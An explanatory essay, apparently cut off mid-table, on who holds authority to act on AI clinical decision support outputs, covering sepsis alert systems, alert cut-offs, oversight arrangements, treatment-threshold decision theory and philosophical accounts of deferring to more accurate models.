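# Authority in AI Decision Support: Who May Act on a Model's Output, and on What Basis

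## From a model's output to an act

Decision support software gives a person information or recommendations about a case they are handling. When that person is a clinician and the case is a patient, the software is usually called clinical decision support. Hospitals have had such software for decades. Older systems follow fixed rules, such as one that triggers a warning when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact badly. Newer systems use models trained on the records of past patients. A model's output is what it returns about a case, which may be a probability, a label or sometimes a recommended action. An intervention is an act that changes what happens to someone, such as giving a drug, refusing an insurance claim or braking a car. Authority in AI decision support concerns who may turn an output into an intervention, and on what basis.

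In most hospitals a clinician still decides whether to act on a model's output, though less uniformly than a few years ago. In 2021 the CPT code set, which American physicians use to report their services, had one code for an AI service. Its editorial panel has since accepted 43, in fields from cardiology to insulin dosing, according to the American Medical Association's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. Since October 5, 2026, patients in Utah have been able to get acne medicine on a prescription that no human wrote, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

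### One alert, from data to treatment

Sepsis is a dysregulated response to infection that can cause organ failure and death. It kills roughly 11 million people a year. Fluids and antibiotics work better the earlier they start, but sepsis takes many forms and clinicians often struggle to spot it, so hospitals have tried hard to predict it.

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina switched on a system called Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in November 2018. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. When a woman arrives with a cough and a fast pulse, for example, the software checks her electronic record every five minutes for new vital signs, laboratory results and drugs given. Once an hour, a neural network combines these with fixed facts such as her age and earlier illnesses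 to estimate her risk, on a scale from 0 to 1, of meeting the hospital's definition of sepsis within the next four hours. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, a qualitative study of the same system, specifies the four-hour window.

If the score is high enough, a red card with the patient's name appears on a tablet held by a rapid response nurse, who works all over the hospital and may never have seen her. The nurse phones the emergency physician, who weighs the score against everything else known about the patient and confirms or dismisses the diagnosis. A patient goes onto the treatment list only after the attending physician (the senior doctor in charge of the case) has confirmed the diagnosis. Emergency department staff then draw the blood and give the antibiotics. The rapid response nurse keeps watching the tablet and calls the bedside nurse if an ordered antibiotic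 has not been given.

This process has four steps. The risk score is a prediction, an estimate of what is or will be the case. The red card and the phone call amount to a recommendation, a proposal about what to do, in this case to evaluate the patient now. The attending's confirmation and orders are the decision, which settles what will happen, and the needle in the arm is the execution. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) draws the same distinctions for AI systems in general, and describes the vocabulary as its own, not an established taxonomy.

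The line between prediction and recommendation is the easiest to miss because software usually does both at once. Someone has to choose the level of risk at which the card turns red, since a predicted risk of 0.6 doesn't include an instruction to act. The team at Duke chose the cut-off based on how many alerts would be correct and how many one nurse could handle, which they put at up to four high-risk alerts an hour. Clinical leaders then checked it against 50 high-risk cases. Whether our patient's card turns red therefore depends on how many phone calls a nurse can make as well as on her blood pressure.

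Duke built its own model, but one organization can develop a model while another decides when its output warrants an alert. *Alert to Action* describes how Ochsner, a health system in Louisiana, used a model developed by its records vendor, Epic. Ochsner tested the model on its own patients, adopted four risk bands, and interrupted staff with an alert only for the top two.

At the University of California San Diego, the bedside nurse largely determines whether a sepsis model's recommendation reaches anyone who can order a drug. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied the model, COMPOSER, in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*. COMPOSER's alert appears when a nurse opens the patient's chart. The nurse can answer that there is no suspected infection, that treatment or tests are already in progress, or that he or she will notify the physician immediately.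 Nurses chose to notify in about 55 percent of cases. Answering "no infection suspected" silences the alert for eight hours.

A patient who is awake and competent can also refuse the drip. A machine can take the last step itself, at least for a small act. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) summarizes a study by Nahass and colleagues of a system that automatically calls out the rapid response team. The researchers found more call-outs and fewer inpatient deaths with the system. No one decides on these call-outs. But calling out the team is a different act from treating the patient, and the software can do the first but contributes only a prediction to the second.

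A prediction can reach clinicians and change little, so the steps that follow it matter. In a trial by Scott and colleagues, hospital sites switched on a visible septic-shock alert in random order. The rate of early treatment was 39.0 percent in one condition and 38.9 percent in the other, according to the review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*. Another randomized study, of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, paired a warning flag with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, as *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports. Because the two studies used different models in different places, comparing them can't show whether the message to the pharmacist made the difference. A July 2026 systematic review, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence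 for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, found that the literature is inconsistent about who receives an alert and what should trigger escalation, which makes such comparisons even harder.

The San Diego results support the same conclusion. For an 80-year-old man with a typical set of other conditions, the estimated wait for antibiotics was 7.7 hours if the nurse notified the physician and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. Some of that gap must come from the nurses' judgment, because they will have notified the physician about the patients who looked worse to them. Among septic patients, 9.5 percent died, compared with a projected 11.4 percent without the alert, but this was a before-and-after study and only one of the two emergency departments showed a significant drop.

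### How an output can be wrong

An alert system produces a false positive when it alerts for a patient who neither has the condition nor is about to develop it, and a false negative when it fails to alert for a patient who has it or is about to develop it.

COMPOSER gives usable numbers. Its developers set the cut-off to catch 80 percent of sepsis cases, and earlier work had found that at this setting about 20 percent of alerts were correct. Imagine 1,000 emergency patients of whom 50 will develop sepsis, with at most one alert each:

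| | Will develop sepsis | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 160 (false positives) | 200 |
| No alert | 10 (false negatives) | 790 | 800 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Four in five of COMPOSER's alerts are wrong, and it is one of the better systems. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a test of a widely used commercial model on 38,455 hospitalizations, in which the model caught 33 percent of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 17 percent of the other patients. At those rates, among the same imaginary 1,000 people, it would raise about 160 false alarms, as COMPOSER does, but catch 17 sepsis cases instead of 40. The comparison is rough because the real patients came from different hospitals.

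The two errors hurt different people. A false negative delays a septic patient's treatment by hours, while a false positive takes up a nurse's attention and sometimes leads to unnecessary antibiotics, a harm that Boussina and colleagues acknowledge they did not evaluate. Lowering the cut-off reduces false negatives but increases false positives. The right cut-off depends on an action threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting.

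A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the event occurs. Of every 100 patients with a score of 0.2, about 20 should develop sepsis. If only 5 do, the model overstates the risk, though it may still rank sicker patients above healthier ones. A nurse who works down a list from the top needs only the ranking, but a hospital that tests everyone above 20 percent needs calibration as well. Calibration alone is of little use. If 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, a model that gives every patient a 5 percent risk is correct for the group but can't help identify the 50.

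### Who acts, and who can stop it

Hospitals and regulators can place a person at different points along the four steps. The basic arrangements are these:

| Arrangement | The software's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Displays a score or finding | Works out what to do and does it |
| Approve | Recommends a specific act | Accepts or rejects it before anything happens |
| Veto | Gives notice of an act, then carries it out | Can stop it in time |
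| Audit | Acts | Reviews some or all of the acts afterwards |
| Alone | Acts | Has no part in individual cases |

The approve and veto arrangements can look almost alike on a screen. But if the doctor is busy with someone else and does nothing, the patient gets the treatment only under the veto arrangement.

The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, which the CPT panel revised in May 2026, covers most of these arrangements. Software that the association classes as assistive or augmentative supplies data or a score and leaves the conclusion to a clinician, which is the inform arrangement. The next three levels are for "autonomous" software. At Level I, a physician must implement or reject each recommendation. At Level II, the physician has a reasonable opportunity to negate an impending action. At Level III, the software starts treatment by itself and continues unless a physician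 intervenes. A physician also reviews its performance, typically over several interventions, so this level falls somewhere between veto and audit. There is no level for software that acts alone. The word "autonomous" can mislead, because it means that the software reaches a clinical conclusion without a doctor's help, and a Level I system still cannot do anything to a patient without a doctor's agreement.

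The same software can move through several arrangements without any change to its code, as Nolla Health's acne service in Utah does. A physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out. For the next 400 patients, the software sends the prescriptions and a physician reviews them afterwards, once a week. From then on, a physician checks at least 10 percent of prescriptions each month, so up to 90 percent may reach patients without a doctor ever reading them. For any one patient, this audit arrangement is close to letting the software act alone.

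Outside medicine the software sometimes acts alone because there is no time for anything else. A car's automatic emergency brake is the familiar case.

These arrangements describe how a system is designed, and practice can drift from the design. A physician who approves everything put in front of her is not performing the role she has on paper. One reason this happens is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong.

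### Five questions inside "who is in charge?"

People who ask who is in charge of an AI system in a hospital may want to know any of five things.

They may be asking who knows best. The model, which updates its estimate for the whole department every hour, could be the best source on whether a patient will develop sepsis in the next four hours, but the patient can probably say better than anyone whether her fast pulse comes from running for the bus.

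Authority can also mean permission to act. Even when the rapid response nurse at Duke is confident in the score, the attending must confirm before treatment starts. Permission to act comes from law, professional licences, hospital rules and the patient's consent. Agreements can change it too. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that Utah officials have agreed not to enforce some of the state's licensing rules against certain companies during trials.

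Whether someone is in control depends on what they can change and when. A doctor who reviews prescriptions on Friday has no control over one that a patient filled the previous Tuesday, regardless of her job description.

Another question is who answers for the result, meaning who must explain it and take the consequences. Each Nolla prescription carries a clinician's name, although no person writes it, so the clinician named on the label does not control its contents.

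The last question is who can object. A patient can ask someone to review a score's part in her care only if she knows the score was used. This is true even if her doctor, her hospital and the developer are all fully answerable to one another.

An earlier Utah trial shows how easily an answer to one of these questions can be mistaken for an answer to another. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions that doctors have already written. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the program's immediate suspension. The board feared that patients would stay on outdated treatment and objected that the state had gone ahead without consulting it. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was approving every renewal before it went to a pharmacy, and that in a second phase clinicians would review each one soon after. This reply concerns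 control and is relevant to the board's fear for patients. Results from the first five months followed in May. Reviewing physicians had agreed with 91 percent of the renewals that the system recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. This is evidence about who knows best, though it comes from a small sample and the company's own physicians. Neither physician review nor an agreement rate, however high, addresses the complaint about consultation. With the acne service, the company met the board before the state gave its approval, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

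The answers can differ because they depend on different things. Knowledge depends on evidence and a track record, permission on rules and consent, and control on timing and how engineers have set up the system. Who answers for harm depends on how institutions assign blame afterwards, and who can object depends on whether anyone tells the patient and whether anyone has the power to reconsider. One answer can change without changing the others. If Duke's engineers retrained their model and it became better at spotting sepsis than anyone on the ward, the nurse would still have to make the phone call.

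## Why a probability does not settle what to do

A model estimates that a patient has a 15 percent chance of having a serious infection. Even if the model is perfectly calibrated and the doctor trusts it completely, she still has to decide whether to give antibiotics now. To do that, she needs to know how much the drug will help the patient if he has the infection and how much it will hurt him if he doesn't, and the model's output includes neither.

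### The treatment threshold

The American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how to combine these quantities. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. It begins with four possible results, each with a utility, which is a number for how good the result is:

| | Patient has the disease | Patient does not |
|---|---|---|
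| Treat | U1 | U2 |
| Do not treat | U3 | U4 |

The benefit of treating a sick patient is B = U1 − U3. The harm of treating a well one is H = U4 − U2. If p is the probability of disease, the expected utility of treating is pU1 + (1 − p)U2, and that of not treating is pU3 + (1 − p)U4. Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves pB − (1 − p)H, so the doctor should treat when

pB > (1 − p)H

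which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. Only the ratio of B to H matters, so the doctor doesn't have to put an absolute value on a week of life or a damaged kidney. She has to judge how many needless treatments she would accept to treat one sick patient.

The doctor should treat the patient at 15 percent if B is 9 times H, because the threshold is then 1/10, or 10 percent. If B is only 4 times H, the threshold is 1/5, or 20 percent, and she should not treat.

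Two people can therefore accept the same output and rightly act differently. Some disagreements about B and H are factual, as when a doctor has the rate of side effects wrong. But a patient whose kidneys are failing has more to lose from certain antibiotics than a healthy patient with the same score, and two patients with identical kidneys may disagree about how bad an unnecessary week in hospital would be. So a doctor who overrides an alert, meaning that she acts against the model's output, may agree entirely with its probability. A hospital that counts overrides to measure how often its model is wrong will get a misleading answer.

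Doctors can often run a test before deciding whether to treat. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) sets two probability thresholds for this case. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Between the two she should test, and above the higher one she should treat without testing. Each action needs its own threshold, even when all of them are based on the same score. The red card at Duke, for example, only prompts an evaluation, which takes a phone call and a blood draw, so it can sensibly appear at a risk far too low to justify the drugs.

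The formula also requires p and the utilities to be independent, a condition people often overlook. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that this condition fails when treatment aims to prevent the event that defines the disease. For example, someone who has had a blood clot in a leg vein may take an anticoagulant to avoid another. If "disease" here means a second clot, the calculation counts that clot twice, once in the probability and again in the utility of going untreated. They instead treat the tendency to clot as certain and ask how high the risk of another clot must be to justify treatment. The threshold is then the harm of treatment, multiplied by how bad the patient considers that harm relative to a clot, and divided by the share of clots the drug prevents.

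Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the drug prevents 80 percent of clots and causes serious bleeding in 4 percent of the people who take it. A patient who minds a bleed as much as a clot should take it if her risk of another clot is above 5 percent. A patient who minds a bleed four times as much as a clot should take it only if her risk is above 20 percent. Many guidelines class a 15 percent risk over five years as intermediate, and at that risk the first patient should take the drug and the second should not. Djulbegovic and colleagues remark that it isn't clear how the guideline categories were calculated.

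### High risk and large benefit

A risk model supplies the probability p, but the threshold also depends on the benefit B. B can't be inferred from p alone, because the patients in most danger do not necessarily have the most to gain.

Many treatments seem to prevent a roughly constant share of bad events whatever the patient's starting risk. A drug that prevents a quarter of deaths saves 5 of every 100 patients whose risk of death is 20 percent, but only 1 of every 100 whose risk is 4 percent. Sinclair, Cook and colleagues derive a rule for such cases. If people are willing to treat at most 40 patients to prevent one death, the drug is worth giving when the risk without treatment is above 1/(40 × 0.25), or 10 percent. *A generalised model for individualising a treatment recommendation* (Marcucci and Sinclair, 2013) builds on the same idea, combining the average effect found in randomised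 trials with a prediction of the individual patient's risk to estimate whether that patient's benefit will exceed the harm.

However, the rule requires the risk *without* treatment, and hospital records mostly show what happened to people who were treated. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known example, a 1990s project to predict pneumonia patients' risk of death so that those at low risk could go home. One of the project's models learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. The pattern was real, because hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which had reduced their death rate to below the average. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that had lowered their risk. The team had also trained a neural network, their most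 accurate model, but decided against using it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern without anyone being able to see it.

The model was sound as a prediction of who would die under existing care, but it would have been a mistake to use it to estimate how many more of these patients would die at home.

Something similar can happen within a single hospital stay. *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* examines a score that a computer recalculates every 15 minutes, partly from orders for antimicrobial drugs. Ordering antibiotics raises the score, though the study could not determine by how much. A high score can therefore mean that a clinician has already suspected sepsis and started treating it, in which case an alert adds little.

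Testing a model after a hospital starts to use it may not reveal the problem. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., 2025) proves that a model can harm a group of patients while still ranking patients well by risk. Suppose a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to everyone, and 40 percent of patients with fast-growing tumours survive two years, compared with 70 percent of the rest. A model learns this, and the centre stops irradiating anyone whose predicted survival is below 50 percent, to spare them a gruelling treatment. But radiotherapy works especially well on fast-growing tumours, and without it only 10 percent of these patients survive. Because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened, the model now separates them even better than before, and a reviewer who checks only the ranking would conclude that it is working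 very well.

In this example, a calibration check would show that something had changed, because the model predicted 40 percent survival and the centre observed 10. But good calibration doesn't prove that a model is useful. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that a model which is well calibrated both before and after doctors start acting on it is useless for deciding on treatment, since its predictions can stay correct only if acting on them changed nothing. This is a problem for hospitals, which commonly treat stable calibration as a sign that a model is working well. To find out whether acting on a model helps, they have to compare patients for whom staff acted on it with similar patients for whom they didn't.

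### Can a model just report the number?

A developer might respond by having the software report only a probability and leaving the doctor to weigh benefits and harms. In the 1950s, philosophers of science argued about whether scientists can likewise report only probabilities and leave that weighing to others.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that values are part of scientific reasoning itself, and don't just influence which topics scientists choose to study. His argument runs as follows:

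1. Scientists, in their role as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. To accept a hypothesis is therefore to decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, in their role as scientists, make value judgments.

Rudner argues that we should want to be very sure before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but can be satisfied with much less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Inductive risk is the later name for the chance that a hypothesis we accept is false, or that one we reject is true.

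Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted most of this but denied the first premise. Suppose a scientist tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and considers it very probable that the whole batch is free of live virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The evidence might be good enough for the monkey and not for the child, in which case neither accepting nor rejecting the hypothesis would suit both. Always using the strictest standard would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. She should give both of them the probability and let each decide.

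Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report a probability of 0.95 is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95, which also requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that the scientist needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He admitted that this was among the most serious difficulties for his view, and that science doesn't seem to work as he described, since physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws without giving them probabilities.

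A risk model fits Jeffrey's description better than any scientist of the 1950s did, because it returns 0.15 without accepting any hypothesis. But Rudner's objection then applies to the people around it. Someone at the hospital has to decide that the model's probabilities are good enough to show staff, and how good they need to be depends on what happens if they're wrong. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes a related point about tests of machine-learning models. If researchers wrongly conclude from such a test that people's life outcomes are hard to predict, governments may run less effective programmes, and the opposite mistake may lead governments to waste money on algorithms that don't work.

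Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, answered Jeffrey differently, arguing that scientists face inductive risk long before they have a hypothesis to accept. They face it when they choose a method, classify what they observe and interpret the results. The probability they report already depends on these choices, but the doctor and the vet can't see them in it.

Her main example is a study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They fed it to rats for two years and looked for liver tumours. Pathologists re-examined the slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and each reading produced a different tumour count. In 1990 the seven pathologists couldn't agree on how to classify some of the slides, so they voted. Counting every borderline growth as cancer may make dioxin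 look more dangerous than it is, which would cost industry money, while counting none may make it look safer than it is, which would harm public health. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would not have solved the problem, because at higher doses the pathologists could see the poisoning under the microscope. After the 1990 reading, the state of Maine relaxed its dioxin rules.

Douglas argues that when the evidence leaves a classification open, the scientist has to choose one way or the other, and should consider who will suffer if that choice is wrong. She doesn't claim that values count as evidence, since wanting dioxin to be safe gives nobody a reason to see fewer tumours.

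The developers of clinical models make choices like these too. The estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of kidney function, comes from a short equation that produces a number without a recommendation. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes how guidelines until 2021 adjusted this number according to whether a patient was Black. The adjustment was meant to make the estimate more accurate, but hospitals began to object that it could delay Black patients' eligibility for a transplant, and a national task force recommended an equation without race. Anyone who had read the number off a laboratory report was relying on a judgment about how to weigh accuracy against that delay.

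The records a model learns from raise the same issue. Ugwu, Fritz and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups*, trained a model to detect infections in older people from motion and door sensors in their homes. Nurses who spoke to the residents once a week decided which days counted as infected. The researchers then kept all the infected days but only those uninfected days that came just before or after them, so 56 of the 117 days were infected. This gives the model plenty of examples of infection to learn from. But infected days are far less common in real life, so the model will overstate the risk on an ordinary day unless someone corrects for the difference.

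A model that reports only a probability avoids part of the problem. Jeffrey was right about the last step, because a doctor who sees 0.15 can apply a threshold that suits her patient, but Douglas was right about the earlier steps. People may also react to a number before they weigh anything. *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2021) describes interviews with five clinicians at a children's hospital about a model that predicts cardiac arrest. All five said that a rise in predicted risk would always prompt them to reassess the patient, and one added that this held however little you trusted the output. Five interviews about a model the hospital wasn't yet using are thin evidence, but they suggest that displaying a number can be enough to trigger a minor intervention.

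### What a preset cut-off adds

When software raises an alert at a preset cut-off, the doctor can no longer apply her own threshold to the probability, as Jeffrey wanted. By raising the alert, the software treats the evidence as strong enough to act on, which is the step Rudner's first premise describes. Two doctors whose thresholds for the same patient are 10 and 20 percent will both get the alert at the same moment, or neither will get it.

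The infection detector gives nurses one of three labels, "UTI" (urinary tract infection), "No UTI" or "I don't know". The researchers chose the settings behind these labels, a probability boundary of 0.5 and an error rate of 10 percent, but the labels don't show them. By Pauker and Kassirer's formula, a boundary of 0.5 is suitable when needless treatment does as much harm as necessary treatment does good. That is a strange assumption for a system meant to catch infections before they put old people in hospital, although the "I don't know" label partly compensates by sending doubtful cases to a nurse for a closer look.

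A recommendation in words can hide even more. Yu and colleagues consider a 14-year-old boy who is short but healthy, and whose parents want to know if he should have growth hormone. A language model's default recommendation depends on its training data and on the people who rated its answers during training. A user can also instruct it to take the view of the boy's doctor, his parents or his insurer. Each of these answers contains a threshold that no one can find.

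Net benefit is a way to bring such choices into the open. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* describes it as a simple form of decision analysis that multiplies harm by an "exchange rate", so that harm and benefit are on one scale. For n patients and an action threshold t, the formula is

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t).

The last term sets how much a false positive counts against a true positive. Since t is H/(H + B), this term equals H/B, the harm of a false positive divided by the benefit of a true positive. At a threshold of 10 percent, nine false positives cancel out the benefit of one true positive.

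In the previous section's imaginary group of 1,000 emergency patients, San Diego's COMPOSER model raised 200 alerts, of which 40 were correct. The table compares the net benefit per 1,000 patients of acting on every alert with that of treating everyone. Treating no one always has a net benefit of zero.

| Action threshold | False positives that cancel one true positive | Act on COMPOSER's alerts | Treat everyone |
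|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 38 | 40 |
| 5% | 19 | 32 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 22 | −56 |
| 20% | 4 | 0 | −188 |
| 30% | 2.3 | −29 | −357 |

A score of 22 means that the alerts do as much good as finding 22 septic patients with no false alarms. For someone with a threshold of 20 percent, the same alerts do no net good, and at 30 percent the hospital would do better to switch them off. If treatment were almost harmless, treating everybody would be slightly better than using the model. The widely used commercial model from the same rough comparison, with 17 correct alerts and about 160 false ones, scores just below zero at a threshold of 10 percent.

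A decision curve plots these figures as a graph of net benefit against the threshold. The table keeps COMPOSER's own cut-off throughout, whereas a full decision curve would move the cut-off with the threshold and count, at each point, the patients whose predicted risk is above it. The curve shows a hospital at which thresholds a model is worth having, and two people who disagree about the harms can each read the net benefit at their own threshold.

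It can't show them which place is right. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* suggests that asking about common medical practice is a fairly easy way to get the exchange rate. That may be so, but common practice mostly reflects what doctors are used to, and a patient may not share their view of what is worth risking. Net benefit also counts every true positive as receiving the full benefit of treatment, so the curve will look good even if the treatment doesn't help the patients the model finds, as in the invented cancer centre.

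### Who sets the cut-off

Researchers at Stanford measured how an alert cut-off affected patients. The hospital used the Epic Deterioration Index, a model that estimates how likely a patient is to get suddenly worse. According to The Hospitalist, the model calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes from 31 clinical measures, and a score of 65 triggered an alert. Staff then reviewed the patient together. In earlier testing, about 20 percent of flagged patients deteriorated within 6 to 18 hours, which the team called "accurate enough to warrant a conversation," according to Medical Xpress' *How AI improves physician and nurse collaboration to boost patient care* (2024).

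Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, studied 9,938 patients using regression discontinuity, which compares patients just below a cut-off with those just above it. A patient whose score reaches 64 is much like one whose score reaches 65, but only the second sets off an alert. If outcomes suddenly improve at 65, the alert is the likely reason. The share of patients who needed a rapid response team, moved to intensive care or had a cardiac arrest was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alert.

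That is a large effect for one point on a scale, but it comes from four wards of one hospital, and two of the three outcomes are decisions by staff. A doctor who has just discussed a patient with the nurse may see less need to call the rapid response team, whether or not the patient is any better. Still, patients just above and just below the threshold had almost the same risk and received different care because someone had picked 65. The result also gives a reason to lower the threshold. If the alert helps patients at 65 this much, it would probably help those at 63 too, unless the change produced more alerts than staff could respond to properly.

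Other hospitals have set their thresholds by quite different methods. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020) reports that Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in Northern California set theirs at an 8 percent risk of deterioration within 12 hours. Under the formula, this threshold implies that reviewing one patient who is about to deteriorate does enough good to offset the harm of 11 or 12 needless reviews. That ratio seems reasonable for a review but would be hard to defend for a dangerous drug.

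*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department where an earlier alert had produced so many false positives that clinicians stopped paying attention to it. To avoid a repeat, the team chose a cut-off of 0.05 for the new alert. It caught 76 percent of septic patients, short of the 80 percent target, and the shortfall was partly due to protecting the staff's attention. Choosing the cut-off therefore meant deciding which patients to risk missing. The team may well have chosen correctly, since an alert does not help patients if staff ignore it.

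Whether a patient sets off an alert can also depend on the hospital. In the health system where antibiotics raised the sepsis score, one hospital's alert used that score and was active throughout a patient's stay. The other hospitals used an older checklist, and only in the emergency department. A patient who developed sepsis on a ward could therefore set off an alert in the first hospital but not in the others. Hospitals change their thresholds, too. In *2024 SMFM Global Congress Abstracts*, Michaels, Stanaj and colleagues describe a trial at NewYork-Presbyterian that raised the heart rate counting towards a sepsis alert during childbirth from the usual 90 beats a minute, which many healthy women exceed in labour, to 120. After the change, a pulse of 110 no longer counted as a sign of sepsis. The researchers checked the charts of women with sepsis to find any whom the new alert had missed.

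The people who set these cut-offs decided in advance which patients a clinician would be alerted to and which mistakes the hospital would tolerate, though they never met most of the patients and prescribed nothing. A doctor can dismiss an alert that she thinks is wrong. But if the model puts her patient at 64, below the cut-off, she gets no alert and doesn't know there is a score to question. She may still notice that the patient is ill, but the system won't prompt her to look.

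Whoever sets the threshold therefore exercises part of the authority to intervene, though the clinicians at Stanford still chose what to do after they had talked. Software could return some of that authority to doctors and patients by showing the probability, or by letting them set a cut-off together when there is time and the patient's consent is needed anyway. There is no time for this with an alert that covers a whole emergency department, so someone has to choose a default. Hospitals need rules about who may move a cut-off from 65 to 60 that are as clear as their rules about who may prescribe an antibiotic, because moving it changes which patients clinicians consider treating.

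## Does greater accuracy give a right to be followed?

Suppose a hospital's records show that its model recognises sepsis more accurately than its doctors do. A doctor gets an alert, examines the patient and concludes that the model is wrong. One argument for following the model anyway is that it is right more often than she is. Philosophers studied this kind of argument long before hospitals had such models, because governments and human experts also ask people to set their own judgment aside.

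### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked when people should do as an authority directs instead of acting on their own judgment. His answer, the service conception of authority, is that a legitimate authority helps people do what they already have reason to do. It consists of three claims:

- The dependence thesis: an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs.
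- The normal justification thesis: someone normally has authority over you if you are likely to comply better with the reasons that apply to you by following their directives than by working things out for yourself.
- The pre-emption thesis: a directive replaces some of your own reasons and isn't just added to them.

Raz gives the example of two business partners who can't agree about a debt and ask an arbitrator to settle it. The arbitrator should base the ruling on what the partners owe each other. A partner who treats the ruling as one more consideration to weigh defeats the purpose of asking for it.

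*Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (McMyler, 2014) explains what "replaces" means here. A directive is a reason to do something and also a reason not to act on certain reasons against doing it. People can still think about those reasons. A nurse can believe a protocol is mistaken, say so at every staff meeting, and still follow it.

In later work, Raz added the condition that even a better judge has no authority on matters where it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. For example, a dating service with an excellent record of predicting happy marriages has no authority to choose anyone's spouse.

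In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski gave a parallel account for belief. She holds that when an authority believes something, this gives me a reason to believe it that replaces my other reasons. I am justified in treating someone as an authority if I conscientiously judge that adopting their belief is more likely to give me a belief that survives my own reflection than working it out myself. Zagzebski extends this account to thermometers and satellite navigation, so it applies fairly easily to a risk model.

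Pre-emption demands a lot of the person who defers. In *Doctor Knows Best* (2021), Popowicz recalls suggesting to his dermatologist that a new foam mattress might be causing his rash. "Forget about the mattress," the doctor told him, and he did. If the doctor was better placed to judge, pre-emption requires the patient to give his mattress theory no weight, rather than just less weight. Popowicz explains why in *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*. Suppose an authority is 78 percent confident of something that I doubt. If I give my doubts any weight, my confidence will end up below 78 percent, and so further from the better judge's figure.

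McMyler doubts that Raz's idea carries over to belief. A person can choose whether to act for a certain reason, so there can be a reason not to act for it. Believing something for a reason isn't an action a person can choose in this way, and McMyler can't see what a reason against believing for that reason would be evidence of. He may be right that Raz's exact definition doesn't fit belief, but the practical advice to adopt the better judge's answer still needs to be assessed.

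### The track-record argument

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, uses the name "AI Preemptionism" for the view that the output of a sufficiently reliable AI system should replace its user's own reasons. The main argument for it is the system's track record. Spelled out for a doctor and a diagnostic model, it runs as follows:

1. On a certain kind of question, the model is right more often than the doctor.
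2. She can't tell which of the model's answers are wrong.
3. If she weighs her own reasons against the output, she will sometimes reach a different answer.
4. When their answers differ, the model is more likely to be right.
5. So she will be right most often if she always adopts the model's answer.
6. She ought to form her beliefs in whatever way makes her right most often.
7. So she ought to let the output replace her own reasons.

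Suppose that a doctor and a model both judge whether each of 1,000 patients has a blood clot in the lung, and that a missed clot and a false alarm are equally bad.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 740 | 160 | 900 |
| Model wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

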